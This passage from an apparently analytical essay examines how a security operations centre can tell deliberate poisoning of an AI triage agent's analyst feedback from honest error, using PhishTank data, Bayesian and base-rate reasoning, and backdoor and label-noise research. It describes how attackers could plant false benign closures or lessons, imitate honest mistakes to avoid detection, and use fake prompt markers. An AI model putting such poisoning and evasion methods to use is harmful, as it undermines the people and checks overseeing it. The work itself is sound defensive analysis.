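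PhishTank's volunteers, who report suspected phishing sites and vote on each other's reports, show how honest people can look coordinated. *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) analyzed about 880,000 of their votes. PhishTank did not publish how each person voted, so the researchers could not count errors directly. Instead, they picked out 161 people who had cast most of their votes on reports where voters disagreed. These people's votes coincided on the same reports 413 times, when random choice would have produced fewer than five such overlaps.

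Moore and Clayton considered collusion possible but thought it more likely that well-meaning people had made the same mistakes. Some of the overlap also comes from how Moore and Clayton selected the group. Only about 3% of reports were disputed, so people who vote mostly on disputed reports will often vote on the same ones. Even if these voters chose at random among the disputed reports, their overlap would be about 9 to 33 times the expected figure, depending on what share of their votes went to disputed reports.

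### Why volume means less in a small team

In a SOC with twelve analysts, a threshold of 20 or 200 accounts is larger than the whole staff. Lowering it to two or three would not solve the problem, because analysts are supposed to act in step. Beutel and colleagues attribute CopyCatch's low rate of false accusations to the fact that most users Like only a tiny fraction of all Pages. Analysts on the same shift, by contrast, work through the same queue, follow the same instructions and often share an office internet address. If two night analysts each close 40 alerts from one noisy rule in a week, and 30 of those closures match within the hour, their similarity is 30 / (40 + 40 − 30), or 0.6.

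Fraudsters also need volume for reasons that do not apply to a SOC. A seller of Likes must deliver a certain number by a deadline, and a spammer must outweigh reports from a vast number of Gmail users. In a SOC, a single false closure can sway the agent on a detection rule that seldom fires. Capping each analyst's share of the labels would not prevent this. The average analyst in a team of twelve supplies about 8% of them, and a thief using one analyst's account could stay well within that share.

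Caps can also discard good labels. On PhishTank, 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. Moore and Clayton calculated that ignoring everyone with more than 5% invalid reports would have excluded 44% of submitters and 8,433 valid reports.

The position paper *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that developers monitor feedback to AI applications for signs of poisoning. It suggests logging each sender's level of authority and how quickly they submit feedback. It also suggests looking for shifts in the distribution of labels, such as a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region, and for feedback that arrives in bursts or at fixed intervals, which may come from a script.

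A 400% rise is striking in an application with thousands of ratings, but less so in a SOC. If a rule produces one benign closure a month on average, a 400% rise means five. Even if alerts arrive independently, five or more closures will occur in about one month in 270. In a SOC with 300 such rules, this would happen about once a month by chance, and more often in practice because real alerts tend to come in clusters. A small team can learn more from what the labels concern and who entered them.

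### Concentration on particular indicators

To make an agent ignore a later intrusion, an attacker has to teach it to dismiss something the intrusion will involve, such as a domain, an account or a tool. Moore and Clayton describe a "selfish attacker" on PhishTank, who votes down reports about her own phishing sites and doesn't care about anyone else's. False closures that share an indicator could have the same motive.

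Honest errors can also cluster on one indicator, so the share of wrong benign closures that involve a single indicator can be a badly misleading measure of manipulation. In the Illinois data, nearly all the alerts from successful attacks came from a single incident. If analysts had wrongly closed a random tenth of those alerts, about 99% of their mistakes would have concerned that incident.

A better measure is the fraction of alerts that analysts closed as benign, among all alerts that involve the indicator and concern real malicious activity. The baseline is the same fraction for other real threats that triggered the same rule and were about as hard to judge. If analysts dismissed nine of ten alerts about one malicious domain but only two of ten about comparable domains, they were probably treating that domain differently. Alerts closed in bulk should again count as one decision.

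An honest but mistaken belief can produce the same gap, for instance if the domain is on an outdated list of approved suppliers or analysts copied a colleague's incorrect note.

The result depends on how broadly the SOC defines an indicator. One gang in the PhishTank data put a different web address in each spam email. Its addresses accounted for 120,662 submissions but used only 3,260 domains, so counting by full address would have missed the connection. A SOC should therefore also group closures by domain, account and software tool.

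Attackers can avoid standing out by choosing something that also appears in alerts analysts close honestly. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) describes intruders who installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate remote-support program. They disguised the download as a software update and tried to make the installed program look like part of Windows. If a company's IT department also used ScreenConnect, a few false closures about it would be hard to spot among the correct ones. They would also help the intruder more than false closures about a single domain, because the agent might learn to accept ScreenConnect wherever it appeared.

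### Errors that all run toward "benign"

An attacker who wants an intrusion ignored needs malicious alerts to be wrongly closed as benign, and usually gains nothing from false alarms. If all of one analyst's errors, or all the errors on one rule, are malicious alerts labeled benign, this could be a sign of poisoning.

The SOC should compare two error rates: the share of real threats closed as benign and the share of harmless alerts marked malicious. In the European field study by Moosmann and colleagues, these were 17% and 11%. An analyst's baseline is colleagues' rates on the same types of alert. Raw counts are less useful because they depend on how many threats there were to miss. If 10,000 alerts include 10 real threats, an honest analyst who misses 10% of threats and wrongly flags 2% of harmless alerts will make one wrong benign closure and about 200 false alarms.

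The way a SOC looks for errors can also create a one-sided pattern. A team that suspects poisoning may reread only benign closures, so every error it finds will be a malicious alert labeled benign. Normal work tends to uncover the opposite error, harmless alerts that were escalated, because somebody investigates each escalation but few people reopen benign closures. To compare the two error rates fairly, the SOC has to review random samples of both benign closures and escalations.

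Time pressure or a faulty runbook can lead honest analysts to label more alerts "benign". Software settings can also change the share of benign labels within a day. The newsletter adversarylab reported in *Microsoft is auto closing your alerts* that built-in alert tuning rules for Microsoft's Defender would go live on February 5. A SOC unaware of such a change might suspect an attacker when closures suddenly jumped.

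A careful attacker can add a few false alarms to balance the errors, and some attackers may prefer false alarms. Moore and Clayton also describe an "undermining attacker", who tries to get legitimate sites listed as phishing so that people stop trusting the service. An attacker could do the same to a triage agent by teaching it to flag harmless activity until analysts stopped reading its summaries, as Elastic's analysts once did.

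### Closures before an intrusion

An attacker has to plant a label early enough for the agent to learn from it. In a pipeline like Elastic's, a false closure takes effect immediately but lasts only 30 days, while a false label in training data has no effect until the developer trains and releases a new model. Investigators therefore have to search back about a month for a pipeline like Elastic's, but to the last training run or earlier for a trained model.

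A rise in benign closures on the rules that the intrusion later triggered, compared with earlier months, might mean that someone was preparing the agent. But intruders often use the same tools as administrators, so a busy month for the IT department can cause the same rise. In a slow intrusion, the early closures may also be alerts from the intrusion itself that analysts closed by mistake.

The DFIR Report describes an intrusion that went from first access to the launch of Akira ransomware in about 44 hours, which left little time for preparation. A more patient attacker could spread a few false closures over several weeks so that no month looks unusual.

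### Closures during an intrusion

The false closures in the Huntress incident happened during the attack. To detect similar closures, a SOC can check how quickly someone closed each case, whether that person opened the evidence first, and whether they were assigned to the case. It can also check whether the same account reversed any protective measures, such as isolating a machine.

Earlier incidents are a better baseline than quiet days for judging what analysts do during an emergency, because emergencies change how people work. Analysts may combine dozens of duplicate alerts into one case and close the rest within seconds. A manager may tell them to reconnect a machine before it is fully clean because the business needs it. An account that closes reports, reconnects machines and removes monitoring software together is more suspicious than one that does only one of these.

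An intruder can avoid this pattern by deceiving an honest analyst into closing the alert. The speed of the closure, the account used and the steps taken will then look normal.

### Changes after an intrusion

Intruders often remove traces of their work. Storm-2949, the group in Microsoft's 2026 report, changed a database server's firewall rules to gain access, stole data and then deleted the rules. On other machines, its script tried to clear the Windows event logs and the command history. Someone who poisoned a SOC's feedback might rewrite a closure note, change a disposition or delete a lesson after the agent had followed it.

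The SOC can see edits to closed cases only if it keeps the old version of each entry, along with the editor's name and the time of the edit. It can then compare the number of these edits with the usual rate of corrections.

Most silent changes to past decisions will be honest. PhishTank sometimes reversed a decision after a complaint and overwrote the old result without a public record. After noticing this, Moore and Clayton began rechecking the records and found 42 reversals, 12 of them overturning unanimous votes. In 39 of the 42 cases, PhishTank had wrongly listed a legitimate site or another kind of scam as phishing. Investigators who found similar changes after a break-in might suspect a cover-up.

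A poisoner can also simply leave the false closure alone, since an old benign closure attracts less attention than a recent edit.

### The bias of searching backward

Investigators usually find an intrusion first and then search earlier closures for anything odd. They are likely to find something even if nobody planted it. Suppose 150 closures in the previous month involved the machines and accounts that the intruder later used, and 1% of honest closures look odd because the analyst worked at a strange hour, wrote almost nothing or finished in seconds. If these oddities occur independently, the chance of finding at least one among 150 honest closures is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%.

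The chance grows if the investigators extend the search to two months, or decide what counts as an odd closure only after reading the closures. Knowing that an intrusion followed also makes an ordinary shortcut look suspicious.

To reduce this bias, the team should decide before opening the records what counts as an odd closure and how far back to look. It should then run the same search on similar machines and accounts that the intruder did not touch, preferably with a reviewer who does not know which ones the intruder touched. If the comparison group has just as many odd closures, those near the intrusion are weak evidence of manipulation.

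Searching backward from known incidents also misses the most successful poisoning, because if a false label kept the SOC from ever discovering an intrusion, there is no incident to start from.

### Unusual accounts and sessions

A thief using a stolen analyst account may sign in from a new place or device. Investigators can compare each sign-in with the account's history of IP addresses, devices, working hours and authentication methods. In the Storm-2949 intrusion, the attackers probably posed as IT support and persuaded employees to approve a password reset, then registered their own phone as the new authentication device. Feedback that arrives soon after such a change deserves a closer look, although honest analysts also buy new phones, travel and work from home.

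The thief can avoid these signs by working through the company's own network. In the Huntress case, the ransomware operators connected through the customer's remote-access system, so their machines had internal addresses and looked trusted. The sign-in to the Huntress portal stood out mainly because Huntress already knew the address.

Checking for other changes to the account can help. A mailbox rule that deletes vendors' security emails, as in the Octo Tempest intrusions, is harder to explain innocently than a sign-in from a hotel. Microsoft's *Protecting customers from Octo Tempest attacks across multiple industries* (2025) describes an automatic defense that disables an account the group is using and ends its open sessions. Disabling the account prevents more false closures, but the SOC still has to find those already in the agent's memory or case history.

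An insider signs in from their usual place and device, so the SOC has to look at which cases they handle. Repeatedly closing alerts from outside their assigned queue is one possible sign of manipulation. It is fairest to compare analysts with colleagues in the same role and shift, because senior analysts and specialists often take over other people's cases for good reasons. An insider can avoid this pattern by mislabeling only the alerts they are assigned.

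Some insiders may have been attackers from the start. Microsoft reports that a group it calls Jasper Sleet gets its members hired as remote IT contractors under false identities to gain long-term access. If one of them worked in a SOC, comparing the account's activity with its history would reveal nothing, because the same person would have been using it all along.

Accounts that can give feedback but rarely do are another risk. They may belong to a former project member or an administrator who received broad permissions for some other task. A SOC can list every account with feedback rights and flag an account's first feedback after a long gap. But people who seldom give feedback also make honest mistakes more often. On PhishTank, voters rejected 44% of the reports from people who submitted only one, compared with 1.2% for the most active group.

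Requiring an account to build a good record first would not stop a patient attacker. About 97% of the reports on PhishTank were valid, so an attacker could earn a reputation for accuracy by voting "phish" every time. In a SOC, the equivalent is usually to answer "benign" every time, which would almost always be right if real threats were as rare as successful attacks in the Illinois data.

Automated playbooks, scripts that handle routine alerts, look suspicious by most of these measures. They work at night, close alerts within seconds, write identical notes and often run at fixed intervals. Zhang and colleagues' timing signals would flag many of them. Reviewers should therefore compare each script's output with its own earlier output and with the number of alerts it received.

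An intruder could also change the script instead of closing alerts by hand. One added exception could produce hundreds of wrong benign closures under a trusted account name, and that account's sign-in history would look normal. The SOC therefore needs to record who changed the script. Microsoft explains that Azure's activity log records when someone creates or changes a suppression rule, which hides matching alerts. An attacker can still make such a change look routine by using the account of the engineer who normally maintains the rules.

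### The content of written reasons

Agents like Elastic's and Microsoft's use analysts' written reasons to decide how broadly a verdict applies, so a poisoner has a motive to write a reason that covers more than the current alert. "Updater for new expense tool" covers only one program, while "scripts on payroll laptops are normal" could lead the agent to dismiss a later attack.

The most useful check is whether the facts in a note are true. If a note mentions an IT rollout, someone can look up whether the rollout included that script on that machine. The European field study found that wrong or vague reasons are common. A specific claim that turns out to be false, such as a reference to a change request that doesn't exist, is stronger evidence of manipulation than a vague note. But an honest analyst may have copied the false reference from an intruder's email.

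Near-identical notes from several accounts may mean one person wrote them all. They may also come from a template, a copied old case, or a button that fills in the agent's explanation. The SOC should remove text from these sources before comparing what analysts wrote themselves.

Zhang and colleagues suggest scanning the text that an application retrieves for commands and for markers that imitate the structure of a prompt. These markers can trick a language model into treating the text after them as instructions instead of data. Commands are suspicious in a web page or a log file, but they are normal in feedback because analysts are supposed to tell the agent what to do. Microsoft's own sample comment about shared documents, for example, is an instruction. Analysts have much less reason to include a fake prompt marker, although one might paste it in while describing a malicious email.

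They also propose logging who changes each entry in an agent's memory and which entries the agent reads before each answer. If the agent read the same lesson before several missed attacks, the SOC would have good reason to examine it, though an honest but mistaken lesson would produce the same pattern in the logs.

An attacker with access to the case history can make a note hard to distinguish from a real one by copying a colleague's old explanation and changing only the domain name. The note will match the SOC's usual style, and the reason it gives may have been true of the original case.

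## How much do these patterns prove when poisoning is rare?

A pattern is evidence of poisoning only to the extent that poisoning produces it more often than honest work does. The conclusion also depends on how common poisoning is. Suppose a SOC re-reviews its old alerts and finds that 12 alerts on one domain were malicious, and that analysts had closed six of them as benign. Every input in this example is an assumption.

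| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Malicious alerts on the domain | 12 |
| Number that analysts closed as benign | 6 |
| Honest miss rate | 10% |
| Indicators searched, each with 12 malicious alerts | 2,000 |
| Odds of poisoning before seeing the evidence | 1 to 1,000 |
| Chance of six or more misses if someone poisoned the feedback | 0.5 |
| Closures came around the time of an intrusion | 6 times as likely under poisoning |
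| Closures came from an unusual session | 25 times as likely under poisoning |

The miss rate is at the low end of the 10–15% that Begimher and colleagues give for experienced analysts. Only a very large SOC, or a firm that monitors many customers, would have 2,000 indicators with so many malicious alerts each.

### If honest mistakes are independent

Suppose each malicious alert has a 10% chance of an honest miss, whatever happened to the other alerts on the domain. The number of misses then follows the binomial distribution. If *n* is the number of alerts, *p* the miss rate and *k* the number of misses:

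P(*k* misses) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The last two factors give the chance that *k* particular alerts are missed and the rest are caught. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose those *k* alerts. There are 924 ways to miss exactly six of 12 alerts, so the chance of exactly six misses is 924 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9⁶, or about 0.00049. Adding the chances of seven through 12 misses gives 0.00054, or about one in 1,850.

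This evidence is weaker than it looks because the SOC searched 2,000 indicators. Even if analysts handled all of them honestly, the search would flag about one on average (2,000 × 0.00054), and the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 66%.

This is the problem of multiple testing. A result that is unlikely in any one test becomes likely to appear somewhere in a large number of tests. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the risk for the whole search below 5%, the SOC would flag a domain only if its result had a probability below 0.05 / 2,000, or 0.000025. Analysts would have to miss at least eight of the 12 to meet that threshold, so six misses would not be enough.

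### If honest mistakes cluster

Honest mistakes often share a cause, such as a faulty runbook or a copied verdict. The beta-binomial distribution allows for this by giving each domain its own miss rate. Most domains get a rate near zero, and a few get a high one. The formula replaces the fixed rate *p* with an average over all possible rates:

P(*k* misses) = C(*n*, *k*) × B(*k* + α, *n* − *k* + β) / B(α, β)

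Here B is the beta function, B(*x*, *y*) = ∫₀¹ *t*ˣ⁻¹(1 − *t*)ʸ⁻¹ d*t*, and α and β determine how the miss rates are distributed. The average miss rate is α / (α + β), and the correlation between two alerts on the same domain is 1 / (α + β + 1). With α = 0.4 and β = 3.6, the average is still 10% and the correlation is 0.2.

With a correlation of 0.2, each miss raises the chance of missing the next alert. After *m* misses in the first *j* alerts, that chance is (α + *m*) / (α + β + *j*). It is 10% for the first alert, 28% for the second if analysts missed the first, and 40% for the third if they missed both. Under the binomial model, it would stay at 10%.

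With this much clustering, the chance of six or more misses on 12 alerts rises to 0.044, about 82 times the binomial figure. A search over 2,000 honest indicators produces about 89 false alarms instead of one. The Bonferroni correction no longer helps, because even 12 misses out of 12 alerts would fail the test, with a chance of 0.00022 against a limit of 0.000025.

A Dutch murder case shows what can happen when a court relies on the simpler model. Lucia de Berk, a nurse, was on duty for 14 of 27 suspicious incidents at the hospitals where she worked, although she had worked only 201 of the 1,734 shifts. A court-appointed expert put the chance of this at one in 342 million. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) explains that he had wrongly multiplied the results from separate wards, and that his model gives about one in 3.8 million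 without that mistake. The chance rises to one in 49 when the paper lets the incident rate vary from nurse to nurse, as the beta-binomial model lets the miss rate vary from domain to domain.

Gill and colleagues assumed a large amount of variation between nurses instead of measuring it. Under their assumption, in two-thirds of random pairs, one nurse would have at least twice the other's rate. So one in 49 is not a reliable estimate either, but it shows that an unchecked assumption could change the answer by a factor of tens of thousands. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after she had been convicted of seven murders.

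### Why rarity matters

In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report for Britain's Royal Statistical Society, Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) warn against a common misreading of such figures. The 0.00054 is the chance of seeing so many misses if the analysts were honest. Mistaking it for the chance that the analysts were honest, given so many misses, is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, and it would make poisoning seem 99.95% certain.

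People make the mistake partly because they ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before considering the evidence. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) brought this point to computer security. It begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also about 10,000 who are healthy. A person who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

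He then imagines a small computer network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. At one in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false. Catching a larger share of the intrusions makes little difference, because false alarms come from harmless records and nearly all the records are harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

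The same reasoning applies to the search for poisoned domains. If the odds of poisoning are 1 to 1,000, about two of the 2,000 domains are poisoned, and the search will catch one of them on average. If honest mistakes are independent, the search will also flag about one clean domain, so a flagged domain has roughly an even chance of being poisoned. If honest mistakes cluster, the search will flag about 90 domains, of which only about one is poisoned.

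### Combining the evidence

Bayes' rule does the same calculation without counting domains, and makes it easy to add more evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence are called the prior odds, and the odds after it the posterior odds. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the evidence under poisoning divided by its chance under honest error. For the misses, it is 0.5 / 0.044, or about 11, if mistakes cluster, and 0.5 / 0.00054, or about 920, if they are independent. If several pieces of evidence are independent of each other, their ratios can be multiplied. With clustering, the posterior odds are:

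(1 / 1,000) × 11.25 × 6 × 25 ≈ 1.69

Odds of 1.69 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.69 / 2.69, or 63%. The table adds the evidence one piece at a time.

| Evidence included | Probability of poisoning if mistakes cluster | If mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Six or more misses | 1.1% | 48% |
| And the timing | 6.3% | 85% |
| And the unusual session | 63% | 99% |

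The two columns use the same facts about the domain, but an investigator using the binomial model would be almost sure of poisoning, while the clustered model still leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the analysts made honest mistakes.

The prior odds already reflect that most of the 2,000 domains are clean, so the SOC should not also apply a Bonferroni correction. It also has to include the checks that found nothing suspicious, because multiplying only the suspicious signals could make almost any domain look poisoned. For example, if the analysts' written reasons turn out to be true, and true reasons are half as likely under poisoning as under honest error, the likelihood ratio of 0.5 lowers the probability of poisoning from 63% to 46%.

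### When two signals share a cause

Multiplying 6 by 25 assumes that the timing and the unusual session are independent, but overnight incident work can produce both. For example, an analyst whose manager calls her at 3 a.m. may sign in from home on a laptop she rarely uses and close alerts while an intrusion is under way.

Suppose that among 1,000 groups of honest closures, 100 have the suspicious timing and 20 come from an unusual session. Among 1,000 groups of poisoned closures, 600 have the timing and 500 come from an unusual session. These counts give the assumed ratios of 6 and 25. If the two signals are independent within each set, about 2 of the honest groups and 300 of the poisoned ones will have both, a combined ratio of 150.

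Now suppose that incident work accounts for most of the honest unusual sessions, so that 12 honest groups have both signals instead of 2. The combined ratio falls to 300 / 12, or 25, the same as for the unusual session alone, so the timing adds no evidence. The probability of poisoning drops from 63% to 22%. If tired analysts also miss more on incident nights, so that the chance of six or more misses through honest error is 0.2 instead of 0.044, the probability of poisoning drops to 6%.

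The signals can also be linked under poisoning, which raises the probability. If a thief used a stolen account only around the time of the intrusion, all 500 poisoned groups with an unusual session would also have the suspicious timing. With 12 honest groups and the original chance of 0.044, the probability would be 32%.

Green and colleagues give a similar example from a hospital. In their invented data, suspicious deaths are more frequent when a certain nurse is on duty, and a difference that large would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time. But she works mostly mornings, when more patients die regardless of who is on duty. Once the analysis accounts for the time of day, the figure rises to 38%.

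*Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection*, by Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues, describes a detector that faced the same problem. It scores several features of each action a program takes. Other systems added up such scores or treated them as independent. Kruegel and colleagues instead modeled which scores tend to rise together and how far each one could be trusted, and their detector raised significantly fewer false alarms than one that added the scores. They could test this because they had examples of attacks, but a SOC has no known examples of poisoned feedback, so it can only measure how signals overlap in honest work.

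### Estimating the inputs

A SOC can estimate the honest miss rate by having reviewers re-examine closed alerts and count how many of the real threats analysts had closed as benign. Real threats are rare, so most SOCs would have to add staged attacks to have enough cases to count. The estimate will be rough. If analysts missed 10 of 100 real threats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. In the example with clustering and independent signals, the probability of poisoning would be 81% at a 5% miss rate and 41% at an 18% miss rate.

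Clustering makes the estimate even less precise. If the 100 threats came from domains with 12 alerts each and a within-domain correlation of 0.2, they would provide only about as much information as 31 independent alerts.

To estimate the correlation, the SOC can look at pairs of malicious alerts on the same indicator. If *q* is the share of cases in which analysts missed the second alert, given that they missed the first, then:

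correlation = (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 10% and *q* is 28%, the correlation is 0.2. The final probability would be 99% with a correlation of zero, 80% with 0.1, and 54% with 0.3, so recognizing that mistakes cluster at all matters more than the exact figure. The SOC should leave the suspicious domain out of this calculation. If someone did poison it, including it would make honest analysts' mistakes look more clustered than they are.

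Reviewers' expectations can distort the counts. In another invented example from Green and colleagues, deaths on a ward double for reasons unrelated to a new nurse. Fair reviewers would classify 10 deaths before her arrival and 20 after it as suspicious, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewers who suspect her classify 5 and 30 as suspicious, a difference that would arise by chance only about once in 150 times. In the SOC's case, suppose that two of the six missed alerts were actually harmless, but the reviewer called them malicious because she had heard that the domain was under suspicion. The correct count would be four misses out of 10. With clustering, the probability of that result under honest error is 0.086. The final probability of poisoning would fall from 63% to 47%, even if the probability of the result under poisoning stayed at 0.5.

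The SOC can count how often honest closures show the timing signal, the session signal, and both together. Counting both together is safer than multiplying the two separate rates. The SOC cannot count how often poisoned closures show these signals, so those rates have to come from exercises in which testers plant false feedback, or from judgment.

The 0.5 chance of six or more misses under poisoning is also a judgment. An attacker who needs only one or two false closures to sway the agent has no reason to cause six. If only one poisoner in ten would cause six or more, the final probability of poisoning is 25%. Gill and colleagues similarly argue that, to use Bayes' rule in the de Berk case, the court would have needed a model of how many incidents a murderer would cause, allowing for some incidents that were not murders.

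### The prior odds

The prior odds are the weakest input, and they affect the result as much as any other. Someone could defend odds as high as 1 to 100 or as low as 1 to 100,000. With clustering and the same evidence, the probability of poisoning is 94% if the prior odds are 1 to 100, 63% at 1 to 1,000, 14% at 1 to 10,000, and 2% at 1 to 100,000.

Investigators in the hospital cases can start from a record of past murders. Green and colleagues put the number of proven cases at perhaps a dozen a year among many millions of healthcare workers, but no such record exists for feedback poisoning.

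Re-reviewing closures cannot settle how common poisoning is. If a team examined 3,000 domains and found no poisoning, it could normally conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 1,000. That conclusion holds only if the team would have recognized poisoning, which is what the team is trying to find out. The rate can also change as soon as attackers learn that a company's agent trusts its analysts' closures.

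Axelsson called his own base rates "subjective at present" and hoped that later work would measure them. Until someone measures the base rate of poisoning, a SOC can report how high the prior odds must be for the evidence to make poisoning more likely than not. In the example, with clustering and independent signals, the combined likelihood ratio is about 1,690, so the prior odds must be higher than 1 to 1,690. If incident work links the timing and the session, the threshold rises to 1 to 280, and if incident work also makes analysts miss more, it rises to about 1 to 60. Colleagues who disagree about how common poisoning is can compare these thresholds with their own estimates.

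## When can poisoning not be told apart from error at all?

An attacker can plant false labels that follow the same pattern as honest mistakes, which makes the labels useless for telling poisoning from error. If the attacker instead deceives an honest analyst into giving the false labels, the account, the session and the analyst's intentions are all genuine, so they don't reveal the poisoning either.

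### Imitating honest mistakes

Suppose a SOC receives one alert for each of 200 malicious domains in a month, and its records contain one alert wrongly closed as benign. In one scenario, all the analysts are honest and one of them made a mistake, which was equally likely to fall on any of the 200 alerts. In another, the honest analysts made no mistakes, but an insider picked one of the alerts at random and closed it as benign.

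Each of the 200 possible records has a probability of 1/200 in both worlds. Any test of the labels amounts to a list of records that raise an alarm, so:

P(alarm) = sum of P(record) over every record on the list

Poisoning cannot be told apart from error when the labels have the same distribution with or without an insider. Any test on those labels will then flag an honest team as often as it catches the insider, so a test that catches the insider 30% of the time will also flag an honest team 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1, so the labels don't change the SOC's odds that the feedback is poisoned.

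The agent learns the same thing from both records, so the insider harms its accuracy no more than an honest mistake would. But the insider knows which domain the agent has learned to ignore. An intruder who relied on an honest mistake and picked a domain at random would have a 1 in 200 chance of hitting it.

In practice, an attacker usually adds to the honest mistakes instead of replacing them, so poisoned feedback still differs slightly from honest error. Suppose analysts make an average of five wrong benign closures a month, at random, and an insider adds one. A test that flags every month with six or more would flag 56% of the poisoned months and 38% of the honest ones. No other test based on the monthly count has a wider gap between the two rates. To use the test, the SOC would also have to find every wrong closure.

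Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues make a similar argument about backdoors in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023). A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The altered pictures looked fairly natural and their labels were still correct, but a model trained on them tended to call other animals and objects cats when a hat appeared. A tennis ball worked as a trigger even in the original, unaltered collection.

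Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense against backdoors has to assume something about the normal data or about the attack. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. In a SOC, honest feedback could also contain a phrase that acts like a backdoor trigger. If analysts often write "matches IT rollout" on correct benign closures, an agent may come to trust the phrase too much even though nobody planted it.

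### Information that breaks the tie

With only one label per alert, a SOC cannot even tell how often its analysts are wrong. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example that can be adapted to alerts. Suppose analysts label 70% of one kind of alert as malicious. All alerts of that kind might be malicious, with analysts missing 30% of them. Or only 70% might be malicious, with analysts missing 10% of those and wrongly flagging 23% of the harmless ones.

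Repeat labels help to separate such explanations. If two analysts label each alert without seeing each other's answers, both will say "malicious" 49% of the time under the first explanation and 58% under the second. Two labels per alert still cannot separate some other pairs of explanations, because they supply only two independent figures and there are three unknowns (the share of malicious alerts, the miss rate and the false alarm rate). Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are necessary and sufficient to work out the error rates for a given kind of alert.

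The proof requires that all three labels have the same error rates, that they are more accurate than guesses, and that one analyst's mistake does not make another's more likely on the same alert. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review, also covers labelers with different error rates. The joint answers of three labelers are still enough in that case under mild conditions, and the joint answers of pairs can be enough under additional conditions.

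Having a second analyst label the same alerts can also expose an insider who matches the honest error rate but chooses which threats to mislabel at random. Suppose a fifth of threats are hard, and honest analysts miss half of those but none of the easy ones, so they miss 10% overall. Any threat that one honest analyst misses must be hard, so a second analyst will miss it half the time. But if an insider mislabels 10% of all threats at random, a second analyst will miss only 10% of those. The insider can avoid this difference by mislabeling only hard threats. A low rate of shared misses also doesn't prove bad intent, because an honest analyst with a mistaken belief that nobody else holds would produce it too.

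Trusted labels, such as those from staged attacks, measure an analyst's error rate directly, but an insider who recognizes a staged attack can label it correctly.

Knowing who gave each label also helps. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) prove that a learner receiving data from several sources can approach the best possible accuracy as each source supplies more data, provided an attacker controls fewer than half the sources. In a team of twelve, that would allow for up to five compromised accounts. The guarantee fails if the learner merges the sources and trains on the combined data, however robust the training method. Elastic's Pattern Finder merges sources in a similar way when it reports a single benign share for each rule.

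The result assumes that all honest sources draw from the same mix of cases. In a SOC, the night shift and the specialists see different alerts, so an honest analyst's labels can differ from everyone else's for good reasons. Adding more analysts also may not make up for having too few labels from each.

Session records can also distinguish poisoning from error if an attacker using a stolen account copies the analyst's usual mistakes but signs in from an unfamiliar device. They do not help against an insider who works normally.

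### What imitation costs the attacker

An attacker who imitates honest error has to keep the number of false labels within the range that honest analysts produce. Whether that many false labels can mislead the agent depends on how it uses past cases.

An agent might look up the 50 most similar past cases and follow the majority. If all 50 were real threats, an attacker would need 26 of them wrongly closed as benign. If honest analysts miss 10% of threats and their mistakes are independent, they would make that many errors in about one in nine trillion such groups. If mistakes on similar cases have a correlation of 0.2, they would do so in about 2% of groups, because one faulty runbook can cause errors in most of a group. The attacker would therefore have to make the 26 closures resemble a shared honest mistake, and would need enough access to enter them or enough influence over the analysts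 who do.

An attacker needs only one false closure to mislead an agent that follows the single closest precedent. At a 10% miss rate, one wrong closure on a domain would not stand out, so the attacker can imitate honest error with almost no effort. Planting a false lesson takes just as little effort when the agent saves it and applies it to many later alerts, as Microsoft's agent does.

Elastic's Pattern Finder reads the individual notes and also reports the benign share. One closure that closely matches a new alert could outweigh the other 49. A SOC can test this by adding one, two, five or more false closures to a copy of its case history and checking when the agent's verdict on a known attack changes.

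The attacker also needs a suitable alert to close. An attacker with a stolen account may have to wait for an alert that involves the right domain or tool. Triggering one on purpose is faster, but another analyst may pick it up first and investigate it properly.

### Random errors and chosen errors

Learning theory describes more exactly how much damage false labels do when chance places them and when an attacker does. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys the main results and distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the affected examples are selected. With noise, chance decides which examples an error or an adversary can affect, whereas a poisoner chooses them, within a budget.

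The mildest case is uniform noise, or random flips, at a rate *r* below one half. If a rule for classifying alerts has a true error rate of *R*, the rate at which it disagrees with the noisy labels is:

disagreement = *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × *R*

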